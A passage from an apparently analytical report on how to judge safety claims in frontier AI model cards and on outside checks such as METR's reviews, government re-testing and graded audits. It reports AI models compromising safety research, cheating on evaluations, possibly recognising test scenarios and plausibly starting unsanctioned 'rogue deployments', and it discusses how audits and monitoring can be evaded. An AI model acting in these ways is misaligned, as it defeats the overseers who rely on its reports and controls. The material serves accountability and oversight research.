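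The claim inventory of Vishwarupe and colleagues has three levels of access. These go further than STREAM because they limit what a developer may claim: the fewer people who can check the evidence, the less the developer may claim.

| Disclosure tier | When it applies | What the developer provides | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, version and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
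| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is feasible | Private access for reviewers, and a public summary with reasons for the redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and why neither of the other tiers is possible | Background only, never a threshold or release decision |

Under the proposal, a panel of five to seven people would review controlled evidence on weapons, hacking, deception and systemic risk, and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. The panelists would be unaffiliated academics or staff of national AI institutes, serving fixed three-year terms, and would step aside from cases involving anyone they had worked with in the previous five years. For private material that poses no such danger, such as a company's own scoring software, one suitable reviewer could sign instead.

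Under the restricted tier, a hypothetical developer may report that 90 days of monitoring suggested no increase in incidents, but only as context. Real cards contain many such statements, and readers can apply the rule to them whether or not the developer has adopted it.

A developer might claim that a test is too dangerous to show because the results are embarrassing. Conference reviewers could challenge that claim, and the confidential panel could rule that the material did not need protection. Nobody can challenge or overrule a card's redactions in this way, so an unexplained redaction in a card deserves less trust than the same redaction in a paper that had passed such a review.

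### Hazard, cost and speed

Developers have reason to be cautious about publishing biological tests. A detailed test can show readers which steps are difficult, and detailed results can point them to steps that the model makes easier. Confidential review reduces this risk, but each additional reviewer could leak the material. The few qualified reviewers also tend to have ties to the companies whose tests they would review. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose access logs, fixed terms and recusal to limit them.

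But the risk of helping someone build a weapon justifies much less secrecy than developers sometimes practise. Most of STREAM's criteria concern facts that would not add to that risk, such as confidence intervals, the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and how many days the safety team had to consider the results. The case for secrecy is strongest for sample questions and elicitation, and STREAM already lets developers redact sample questions and use attestation for elicitation.

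McCaslin and colleagues tried to add little work beyond what a rigorous test already requires, and found that many criteria took only a few sentences to answer. The human comparison is an exception. In their example, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. A leading developer can easily afford that but may struggle to find 15 suitable experts. A developer that skips the comparison can still earn credit by explaining why and offering another reference point, which answers the objection about cost but gives readers an explanation instead of a measurement.

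Speed is harder to deal with, because companies write cards to commercial deadlines and evaluators have sometimes had only days, or even hours, to consider the results before a release. A template saves some time, since a developer can describe the threat, the test and the human scores months in advance, then add the model's results when they arrive. But confidential review is poorly suited to frequent releases. The panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would begin with at most five papers per conference cycle, so a company that releases several models a year would need a standing arrangement with reviewers.

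Stricter rules might also lead developers to publish less. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a lab unable to satisfy even confidential review has revealed something about its claim. That is true of a company that makes a claim and refuses review, but if a company stops making claims, readers have nothing to assess, and voluntary standards cannot require it to publish any.

### Three cards from spring 2025

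Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predate STREAM, so their writers could not have followed it. They were also among the most detailed cards of their time. Meta, by contrast, wrote that it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks but did not publish the results.

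For each criterion, Reed and colleagues recorded the best performance by any test in any of the three cards. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met, 8 were partly met, and 7 were not met in any card. This composite makes the developers look better than they should, because none of them came close to it on any one test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

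The three developers often omitted different information. All of them used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without confidence intervals. Each could have filled its gap by copying a rival's practice. But no card included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete falsification condition.

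Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model outscored the experts on three of six tests, with differences on the rest plausibly within the margin of error. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, the added scores are evidence that the model was roughly as good as experts at answering such questions.

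OpenAI's virology result shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI had its models choose one of several possible answers to each question, but SecureBio, which created the test, recommends having models identify every correct answer.

| Model | Choose one answer (OpenAI) | Identify all correct answers (SecureBio) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

A reader of the card would conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1. On the recommended version of the test, o3 scored nine points higher, a lead of about a quarter over o1's score. The difference mattered because OpenAI believed its models were close to its threshold for biological risk, and a tie suggested that o3 was no closer to it than o1.

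Reed and colleagues suggest that these models may have reached a ceiling on the easier version. Most readers would not suspect a ceiling at 59%, and without confidence intervals they could not tell whether the tie was due to chance. OpenAI's questions also differed slightly from those in the final test, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card appeared, and OpenAI had clearly explained a similar change to ProtocolQA, so nothing suggests that it chose the easier version to hide the improvement.

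### Strong results and missing arguments

In the spring 2025 cards, developers reported high scores and concluded that the models were not too dangerous, without giving the reasoning that would connect the two. Better reporting would not have fixed this more basic problem.

OpenAI judged o3 to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, one of which it described as reaching saturation (models score too high for the test to distinguish between them). On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model just below the threshold rather than above it, or what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help people through the crucial stages of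 making a weapon, but the only figures it gave were for six multiple-choice tests.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the level at which it would need stricter safeguards, and repeatedly pointed out that it was weaker than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic could not rule out dangerous capability in Opus 4, so Sonnet 4 could be weaker and still be dangerous. In its previous card, Anthropic had called one set of biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a capability. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that the models fell below the threshold on those tests, without mentioning its earlier judgement.

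The same gap appeared in cybersecurity. OpenAI based its reassurance partly on its models' inability to "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say how many would be sufficient.

The conclusions may still have been right. Answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out, and the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer found no large benefit to novices from models of this generation. But the developers did not have those results when they wrote their cards. They could have explained in a paragraph why the test was easier than the real task and what score would have worried them. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which drew on evidence up to 3 June, found that companies had published fuller safety frameworks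 but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear authority to decide.

### Wider surveys

Reviews of larger samples go into less detail. In 2026, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims on a three-point scale based on OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford.

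| Grade | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

Safety claims were the least verifiable kind, which fits the argument by Vishwarupe and colleagues that claims become harder to check as more depends on them. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of all claims that were well supported, which is almost exactly what treating the 412 claims as independent would give. But the claims came from 92 documents, and a writer who supports one claim properly probably supports the next, so the true uncertainty is likely to be greater. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that another grader would have judged some claims differently. In addition, a sample of Hugging Face cards doesn't represent the long system cards of the largest developers.

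The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced at Stanford, grades companies on how much they disclose. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score was 40 out of 100, and that a weighted average for leading developers had fallen by nine points in a year. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on information about their models, and none adequately disclosed the overlap between their training data and test questions.

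A low score on the index is weak evidence about any particular safety claim. OpenAI scored zero on model information, yet its account of ProtocolQA met a larger share of STREAM's criteria than any test in the Anthropic or Google DeepMind cards that Reed and colleagues graded. Developers also still publish some results much more readily than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks such as MMLU, while benchmarking for responsible AI was growing but not keeping up with the technology.

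### A review of Anthropic's June 2026 card

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research centre, compared the card that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software or private evaluation methods, some on very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers could not select.

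The more serious criticism, from Simula, is that Anthropic's card reported regressions quietly, under a reassuring headline. The card included a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to study its own behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula calls the quiet reporting of these regressions the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

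A sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, so the ratio alone does not show whether Anthropic's summary was misleading. But a reader who relied on the summary would have missed a worsening that an outside tester had measured.

Simula's researchers also criticise Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about test material in its training data, and for adding, without explicitly telling users, a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks. A customer could therefore get worse results than those in the card and not know why. However, Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors', and the researchers found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

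### Developers' replies and the reviewers' limits

Reed and colleagues sent their draft assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered their disagreements before settling the grades. Some of the gaps they found have partial explanations. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its tests internally, and Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, though neither had told readers what combination of results would raise a model's risk level. A company may prefer to weigh all the evidence together because no one yet knows how much each test should count. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results, which the company could later revise with an explanation. This seems a fair compromise, because readers could still tell when a developer had changed its mind after seeing the scores.

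Developers also give government institutes details that they withhold from the public, so testing that a card omits may still have been done. Developers sometimes revise a card after publication, so a reviewer's criticism may apply to a version that readers no longer see. Two days after the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card appeared, Anthropic credited an outside group, CAIS, for its part in a virology test, corrected several figures, and changed its account of the safeguards on using the models for AI development.

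The reviews also have weaknesses. Reed and colleagues examined three cards from one season, in one field, and all three reviewers had helped write the standard they applied. Two people graded most of the tests independently before the group met to settle differences, but only one made the first assessment of Google DeepMind's card. The reviewers acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some grades. They also have the impression that cards have become more detailed over time. Simula's judgement that a headline was too reassuring is even more subjective, and it concerns one company's card.

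These limits make the percentages poor estimates of how the industry reports today. They matter less for individual omissions, because anyone can open a card and check whether it contains a sample question or a human score. Reviewers using different methods and documents also repeatedly found that developers report results more readily than the information needed to check them.

### A procedure for judging a card

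A reader with an hour and one important claim to assess can work through seven steps.

1. Copy out the claim, and note whether it reports a result or draws a conclusion about safety.
2. Find out which version of the model the developer tested, and with which safeguards.
3. List the evidence that decided the matter, and who produced it.
4. Check what the developer compared the model with, and whether the comparison was fair.
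5. Look for the result that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer fixed it in advance.
6. Where the developer withheld evidence, look for an outsider who saw it, and read what that person actually concluded.
7. Rewrite the claim in the strongest form that the evidence supports.

The Evaluation Cards website does part of this for ordinary benchmark scores, rating results on reproducibility, completeness, provenance (who reported the result) and comparability. Safety claims usually need the longer procedure. A good claim to try it on is Anthropic's September 2026 conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

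The claim is a conclusion about safety, and it covers two products because they share a model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added. Those classifiers may stop a user from getting dangerous help, but they are not evidence that the model can't give it.

The third step shows the main weakness, which is that Anthropic relied on few experts. The fourth shows another, since the outside reviewers estimated that the model had a smaller budget than the human participants on the sequence-design task.

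On the fifth step, Anthropic's definition of CB-2 does not include a test result that would count as crossing that threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz complained of the same gap when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic does much better on the sixth step. The outside reviewers saw its evidence and published both their agreement and their reservations, which is more useful than a mere statement that the evidence exists. The weak point is still chemical weapons, for which Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment.

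The rewritten claim would read, "We and our outside reviewers think Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2. This conclusion is based mainly on the judgement of a few experts. We have less evidence on chemical weapons, and we have not published which test results would have changed our conclusion."

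## Outside checks when there is no opponent

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's weapons evidence for Mythos 5.1 saw material that ordinary readers could not, and they published their doubts. But unlike an opposing party in court, they could not demand records. Eight kinds of check can replace part of the scrutiny such a party would provide.

| Check | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who can publish | How it fails |
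|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house challengers | Potentially everything | The developer | The developer | Challengers report to the people they challenge |
| Outside review of an unredacted report | The full report and whatever else the developer sends | The reviewer's donors, or the developer | The reviewer, sometimes subject to a veto | The reviewer tests only the argument it receives |
| Re-testing by a government institute | The model, often before release | Taxpayers | The institute, or the developer in its card | Access is voluntary and short |
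| Graded audit | More at each level | Usually the developer | The auditor, in summary | Low levels rely on the company's word |
| Embedded evaluators | Systems, records and meetings as work proceeds | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Evaluators grow close to their hosts |
| Conference rules | The evidence behind a submitted paper | The conference and its reviewers | The conference | Developers can publish elsewhere |
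| Advance registration | The test plan | The developer, at little cost | The registry | Developers register tests they expect to pass |
| Disclosures by staff | Whatever staff see at work | The employee, if the employer retaliates | A regulator, the press or the employee | Fear, confidentiality agreements, partial knowledge |

### Challengers inside the company

An in-house challenger can see the most and is the easiest to arrange. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the company's February 2026 Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to act on its own in ways that would help cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic gave METR a draft of the team's review. Sharing the draft was good practice, because an outsider who reads the internal objections can check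 whether the final report answers them.

Published documents can also leave out internal dissent. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Three people said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

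METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question again. The survey's title and opening lines also told employees that its purpose was to help rule a danger level in or out. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have been counted as not believing the model was dangerous.

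METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure. But the procedure was lopsided, because Anthropic asked only the people with alarming answers to reconsider. An in-house challenger with any authority should have insisted on questioning some of the other eleven.

### Outside review of an unredacted report

METR first tried this kind of review in 2025, on Anthropic's pilot sabotage report for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and received both the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025). The two 2026 reviews show in more detail what such reviews can achieve.

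Anthropic sent METR the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 11 February. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent back a draft review on 25 February. On 3 March, Anthropic supplied a revised report, which resolved two objections that METR had classed as significant and six as minor. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had not clearly specified what abilities a model would need for sabotage; METR had wanted claims that a test could prove false.

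METR was still unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment. Much of that assessment used artificial scenarios, which the model could probably recognise as artificial. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not looked for cheating in quite the same way for the two models. METR reasoned that if Anthropic's assessment had missed behaviour like this, it might also have missed worse behaviour.

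The reviewers also learned things that a reader of the report could not. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and judged that publishing them would do the company some harm and tell the public little about the risk, though part of one could safely have been published. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its own experiments, which tested whether a model can secretly complete a suspicious side task, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.

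METR was more critical of the section on automated research. It thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, and noted that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating it completely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

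That last reason is sound, but it was available only because Anthropic had already released the model. METR (2026) likewise admitted that it would have been less confident about sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The reviews appeared on 12 March and 8 May, so neither could have informed the decision to release. By May, Anthropic had also released Claude Mythos Preview, which the second review expressly excludes.

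These reviews changed Anthropic's arguments, but none overturned a published verdict, because METR accepted the overall conclusion in all three. METR expected Anthropic to correct its sentence about the survey to show that, after follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR's acceptance of the conclusions could reflect deference. It would also be expected if the conclusions were right but the evidence for them was thin, which is what METR wrote about automated research.

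Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing either of the 2026 reviews. The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic also kept a general right of veto because they were still testing the process. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it was never published. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to protect information about training, and Anthropic required no redactions in the other. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

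### When the outsider writes the report

A reviewer of a developer's report starts from the developer's argument and may overlook dangers it omits. METR tried to avoid this by writing its own risk assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI.

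METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. It expected that limit to change within months. The companies had no right to approve the report, and a company would probably choose a more comfortable conclusion for its own card.

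The companies had other forms of control. Each could leave the project silently before it approved the use of its private information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

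The right to leave silently is the most serious of these limits. If the companies with the worst results can withdraw, the published assessments will make the industry look better than it is, and readers can't correct for this because they don't know who left. All four named companies stayed in this time. A simple remedy would be to publish the list of participants at the start. Readers would then know who left, even if they didn't know why.

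### Re-testing by government institutes

Reviewers can find a bad argument by reading the documents, but someone has to run the model again to discover that a test was bad. OpenAI's own decoy test recorded no attacks by GPT-6 Astra on outside targets, but the UK AI Security Institute ran simulations in which the model did attack them.

The institute is better placed than most checkers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it still needs their cooperation because they decide whether to give it a model before release, in what form and for how long. It publishes more than other government institutes, but still not much, and many readers will see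 its results only as a developer has chosen to summarise them in a card.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the checking. Few governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the speed of development, and concentrating oversight in one institution is also risky. Brundage and colleagues would instead have governments set the rules and supervise private auditors, as in accounting.

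### Audits with graded assurance

An outside tester can assess a model correctly but still misjudge the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor may test the flagship product while a riskier internal version runs with fewer restrictions, or the developer may loosen a filter the week after the test. Even strong protections on the public product matter little if a thief can copy the model from the company's servers.

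They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to state, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, how much confidence the audit supports.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
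| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of test logs, unredacted safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, and sites inspected at short notice | Methods of evasion that no designer foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

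Readers can use the scale to judge how much weight to give a phrase such as "independently audited". At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements on trust, so a clean result is evidence against carelessness but almost none against deceit. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and could discover that the company had reported only favourable results. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

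Two other proposals would make an audit more like a contest. Under the first, conclusions would expire automatically when the facts behind them changed. Under the second, if a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the missing evidence was unfavourable (an adverse inference). This would put the burden of proof on the company, since withholding a record would no longer be safer than disclosing a bad one. Financial auditing standards already contain versions of this rule.

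Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could be paid to carry out such audits, and the contributors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Neither fact makes the scale less useful. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for an external auditor but is voluntary. Its value will depend largely on which level of the scale the auditor's access resembles.

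### Evaluators who stay

An auditor who visits for three weeks sees what the company has prepared. An evaluator embedded in the company for longer can notice when it drops a test from the plan or changes a threshold after the scores come in. An embedded evaluator can also object before release, which METR's reviewers of Opus 4.6 could not do.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Earlier that year METR had set a small precedent with an embedded exercise at Anthropic, in which it attacked the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. An Anthropic employee had initiated the project, and METR used some of the findings in its Frontier Risk Report.

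Familiarity can bias evaluators who share an office with a safety team, because they come to like the team and may want to work there. The company can also end the arrangement or steer them away from a sensitive project. Brundage and colleagues would require cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, and at level 3 would have someone other than the company pay the auditors. A company's pledge to admit evaluators becomes informative once the contract specifies who selects them, whether they can publish without the company's consent, and what happens if the company asks one to leave.

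### Conference rules and advance registration

Unlike METR, a conference can refuse something the developer wants. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose using this power in three stages. In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to the checklist that authors already complete, including whether the paper makes a safety claim about a leading model and whether its numbers have confidence intervals. In the second year, it would run a trial of confidential review. In the third, it would label accepted papers to show which of the three disclosure tiers applied to their claims.

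Penalties would increase with the severity of the offence. Authors who justified their secrecy badly would have to revise, and if they refused, reviewers would mark down their claim in the published review. If they had requested confidential treatment in bad faith, the conference would reject the paper. The rules would apply to any paper that reports testing, for example, whether a model can help with biological weapons, even if the paper avoids the word "safe".

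This remains a proposal. Its supporters can point to the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 and other leading conferences copied as a precedent. But a developer that dislikes the rules can move its safety claims from its papers to its cards, which the rules don't cover. The rules would therefore mainly improve the research that cards cite.

Advance registration takes fewer resources and could apply to the cards themselves. Before testing, the developer would deposit a plan that fixes the model version, the tests, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the falsification condition. A government institute could keep dangerous details sealed and publish only the date. When the card appeared, the institute could easily check, without inspecting the model, whether the developer had run every listed test and kept to its scoring rule and threshold, and report the result.

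A developer could get around registration by running the tests privately first, then registering only the ones it had passed. To prevent this, the registry would have to ask for a log of earlier runs, which only an auditor could verify. Models also change until shortly before launch, so the rules would need to allow dated amendments. A registered test can still be a poor one, like the survey that offered no answer between 0 and 50%.

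### Disclosures by staff

Employees know about failed runs, abandoned tests and rejected arguments, which outsiders would not know to ask about. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels through which employees can report to auditors. For their highest level of assurance, they would add bounties for revealing computing power that the company had not accounted for. Their review of other industries, particularly aviation, suggests that people report hazards only if they are safe from retaliation and the recipient is independent of their managers.

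A report from one employee may be mistaken or spiteful, and few employees see the whole of a safety decision, so such a report is most useful as a lead for someone who can demand the records. The 16-person survey offers a small example. An employee who thought a colleague's answer had been miscounted could have told METR directly, and METR would not have had to depend on Anthropic's correspondence to find out. How far the law protects such an employee depends on the applicable statutes.

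### Audit Cards

An outside check therefore needs documentation for the same reason a model does. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes a format for this, which can be a separate document or a section of a model or system card. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

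Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports published from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside groups. A report earned 2 points for covering a subject comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for omitting it.

| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justification of their choices | 1.10 |
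| Review and corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The reports disclosed a fair amount about the tests but almost nothing about the relationship between the evaluators and the developers whose models they tested. Only three reports, all from developers, mentioned selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, mostly in relation to the people hired to provide human scores for comparison. The sampled reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero on this subject. No report stated what change to the model would make its findings obsolete.

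The scores measure how much a report disclosed, so a careless audit could score well, and a three-point scale hides many differences. But the gap between 1.25 and 0.15 is too wide for the scale to explain. Regulators had not asked for much better reporting. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and 2 for disclosure about access.

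METR's 2026 reviews are a clear improvement because they list the private evidence METR received, the dates of each exchange, the nondisclosure agreement and the veto. Readers can use these details to decide how much less weight to give the findings, which was impossible with most of the reports in the survey.

### Can a chosen checker be an opponent?

The main objection to all of this is that a checker the developer chooses and pays will not want to find much wrong. The history of financial auditing supports this objection. Brundage and colleagues connect the Enron and Wirecard scandals with auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients, and describe some auditing before the 2008 crisis as rubber-stamping. After Enron, American reforms restricted the other services an accounting firm can sell to a company it audits and required lead partners to rotate. Conflicts of interest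 persisted, and the public still mistakenly believed that a clean audit guarantees there is no fraud.

AI evaluators also depend on companies for access to their models, and without it they have nothing to evaluate, even if their funding comes from elsewhere. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). Yet it attributes its offer of a silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions to the need for good relations with the companies.

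The objection doesn't make such checks worthless. METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate even though Anthropic held a veto and could have refused to work with it again, and Anthropic let the criticism appear. This is reassuring about Anthropic, since a company that wanted only a rubber stamp would have chosen another reviewer. It is less reassuring about the system, which lets companies make that choice.

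Rotating outside checkers stops them from growing too close to one company, but it loses the knowledge they have built up. METR's second review of Opus 4.6, for example, drew on private material from the first. The field may also have too few people for rotation. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred worked full time on evaluating the safety of leading models. Rotating individuals within a larger organisation would be more practical than rotating organisations.

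Pooled funding has better evidence behind it, though from another industry. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed how factories got their pollution audits. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were much less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show how much the funding alone achieved. Smokestack emissions are also easier to measure than the risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues mention levies, insurers and funds run by regulators as possible ways to fund AI audits, but recommend none of them yet because evidence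 is scarce.

A central fund would do little for AI evaluators unless it came with guaranteed access, because a developer that could no longer withhold an auditor's pay could still refuse access.

If customers or investors could sue over a negligent audit, auditors would have as much reason to fear giving false reassurance as angering a client, and a vague statement of approval would become expensive. Liability might also drive out the small non-profit groups that do most of this work, or lead them to sign only statements too cautious to be useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, which would leave negligent auditors liable.

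Guaranteed publication rights should come first. They are the easiest remedy to adopt, because they need only a different contract clause, and the Frontier Risk Report shows that four large developers will accept one. An evaluator with this right can still be timid, but the developer can no longer suppress a result it dislikes. Until that clause is standard, a developer that quotes an outside check in a card should state beside it what the checker saw and when, who paid, and whether the company could have stopped publication.

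## What advertising, securities and drug law require of a claim

Most outside checks on a card depend on the developer's consent. American law already requires some sellers to support their claims whether or not they consent, and advertising, securities and drug law offer models for cards. The applications to cards below are the author's own unless a source is named.

| | Advertising | Securities | Drugs |
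|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | A reasonable basis, which varies with the claim | No set tests, but statements must be true and not misleading | Well-controlled trials of effectiveness, and thorough safety tests |
| When it must exist | Before the claim first appears | When the company makes the statement | Before sale |
| Who checks | A federal agency, competitors and an industry body | Investors, a federal agency and, for the accounts, auditors | A federal agency that examines the data itself |
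| If it is missing | An order to stop, and sometimes payments | Damages or penalties if the statement misled investors | No approval, so no lawful sale |

### Evidence before the claim

In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, established the rule that an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for a claim before making it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a legal commentary on the decision, quotes the agency's warning that a claim without such a basis is unlawful "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true". The reason is that buyers assume a company making a factual claim has grounds for it.

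The FTC (1984) listed six factors that determine how much evidence a claim needs: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the amount experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement mentions evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least the evidence the advertisement describes. It also needs support for anything a reasonable reader would take the wording to imply.

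*In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (2012), by former senior FTC officials Howard Beales, Timothy Muris and Robert Pitofsky, explains that the agency weighs the harm from allowing a false claim against the harm from banning a true one. Either harm can be serious when the claim is in a model or system card. A false assurance about weapons could lead to deaths, while banning a true one would leave customers without information they need.

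A company must have evidence for a claim before making it, and collecting the evidence afterwards does not undo the violation. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, how good the original evidence was, or how broad an order should be. Under this rule, a developer that called its model safe before it finished testing would have broken the law even if the results later supported the claim.

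### The Workado case

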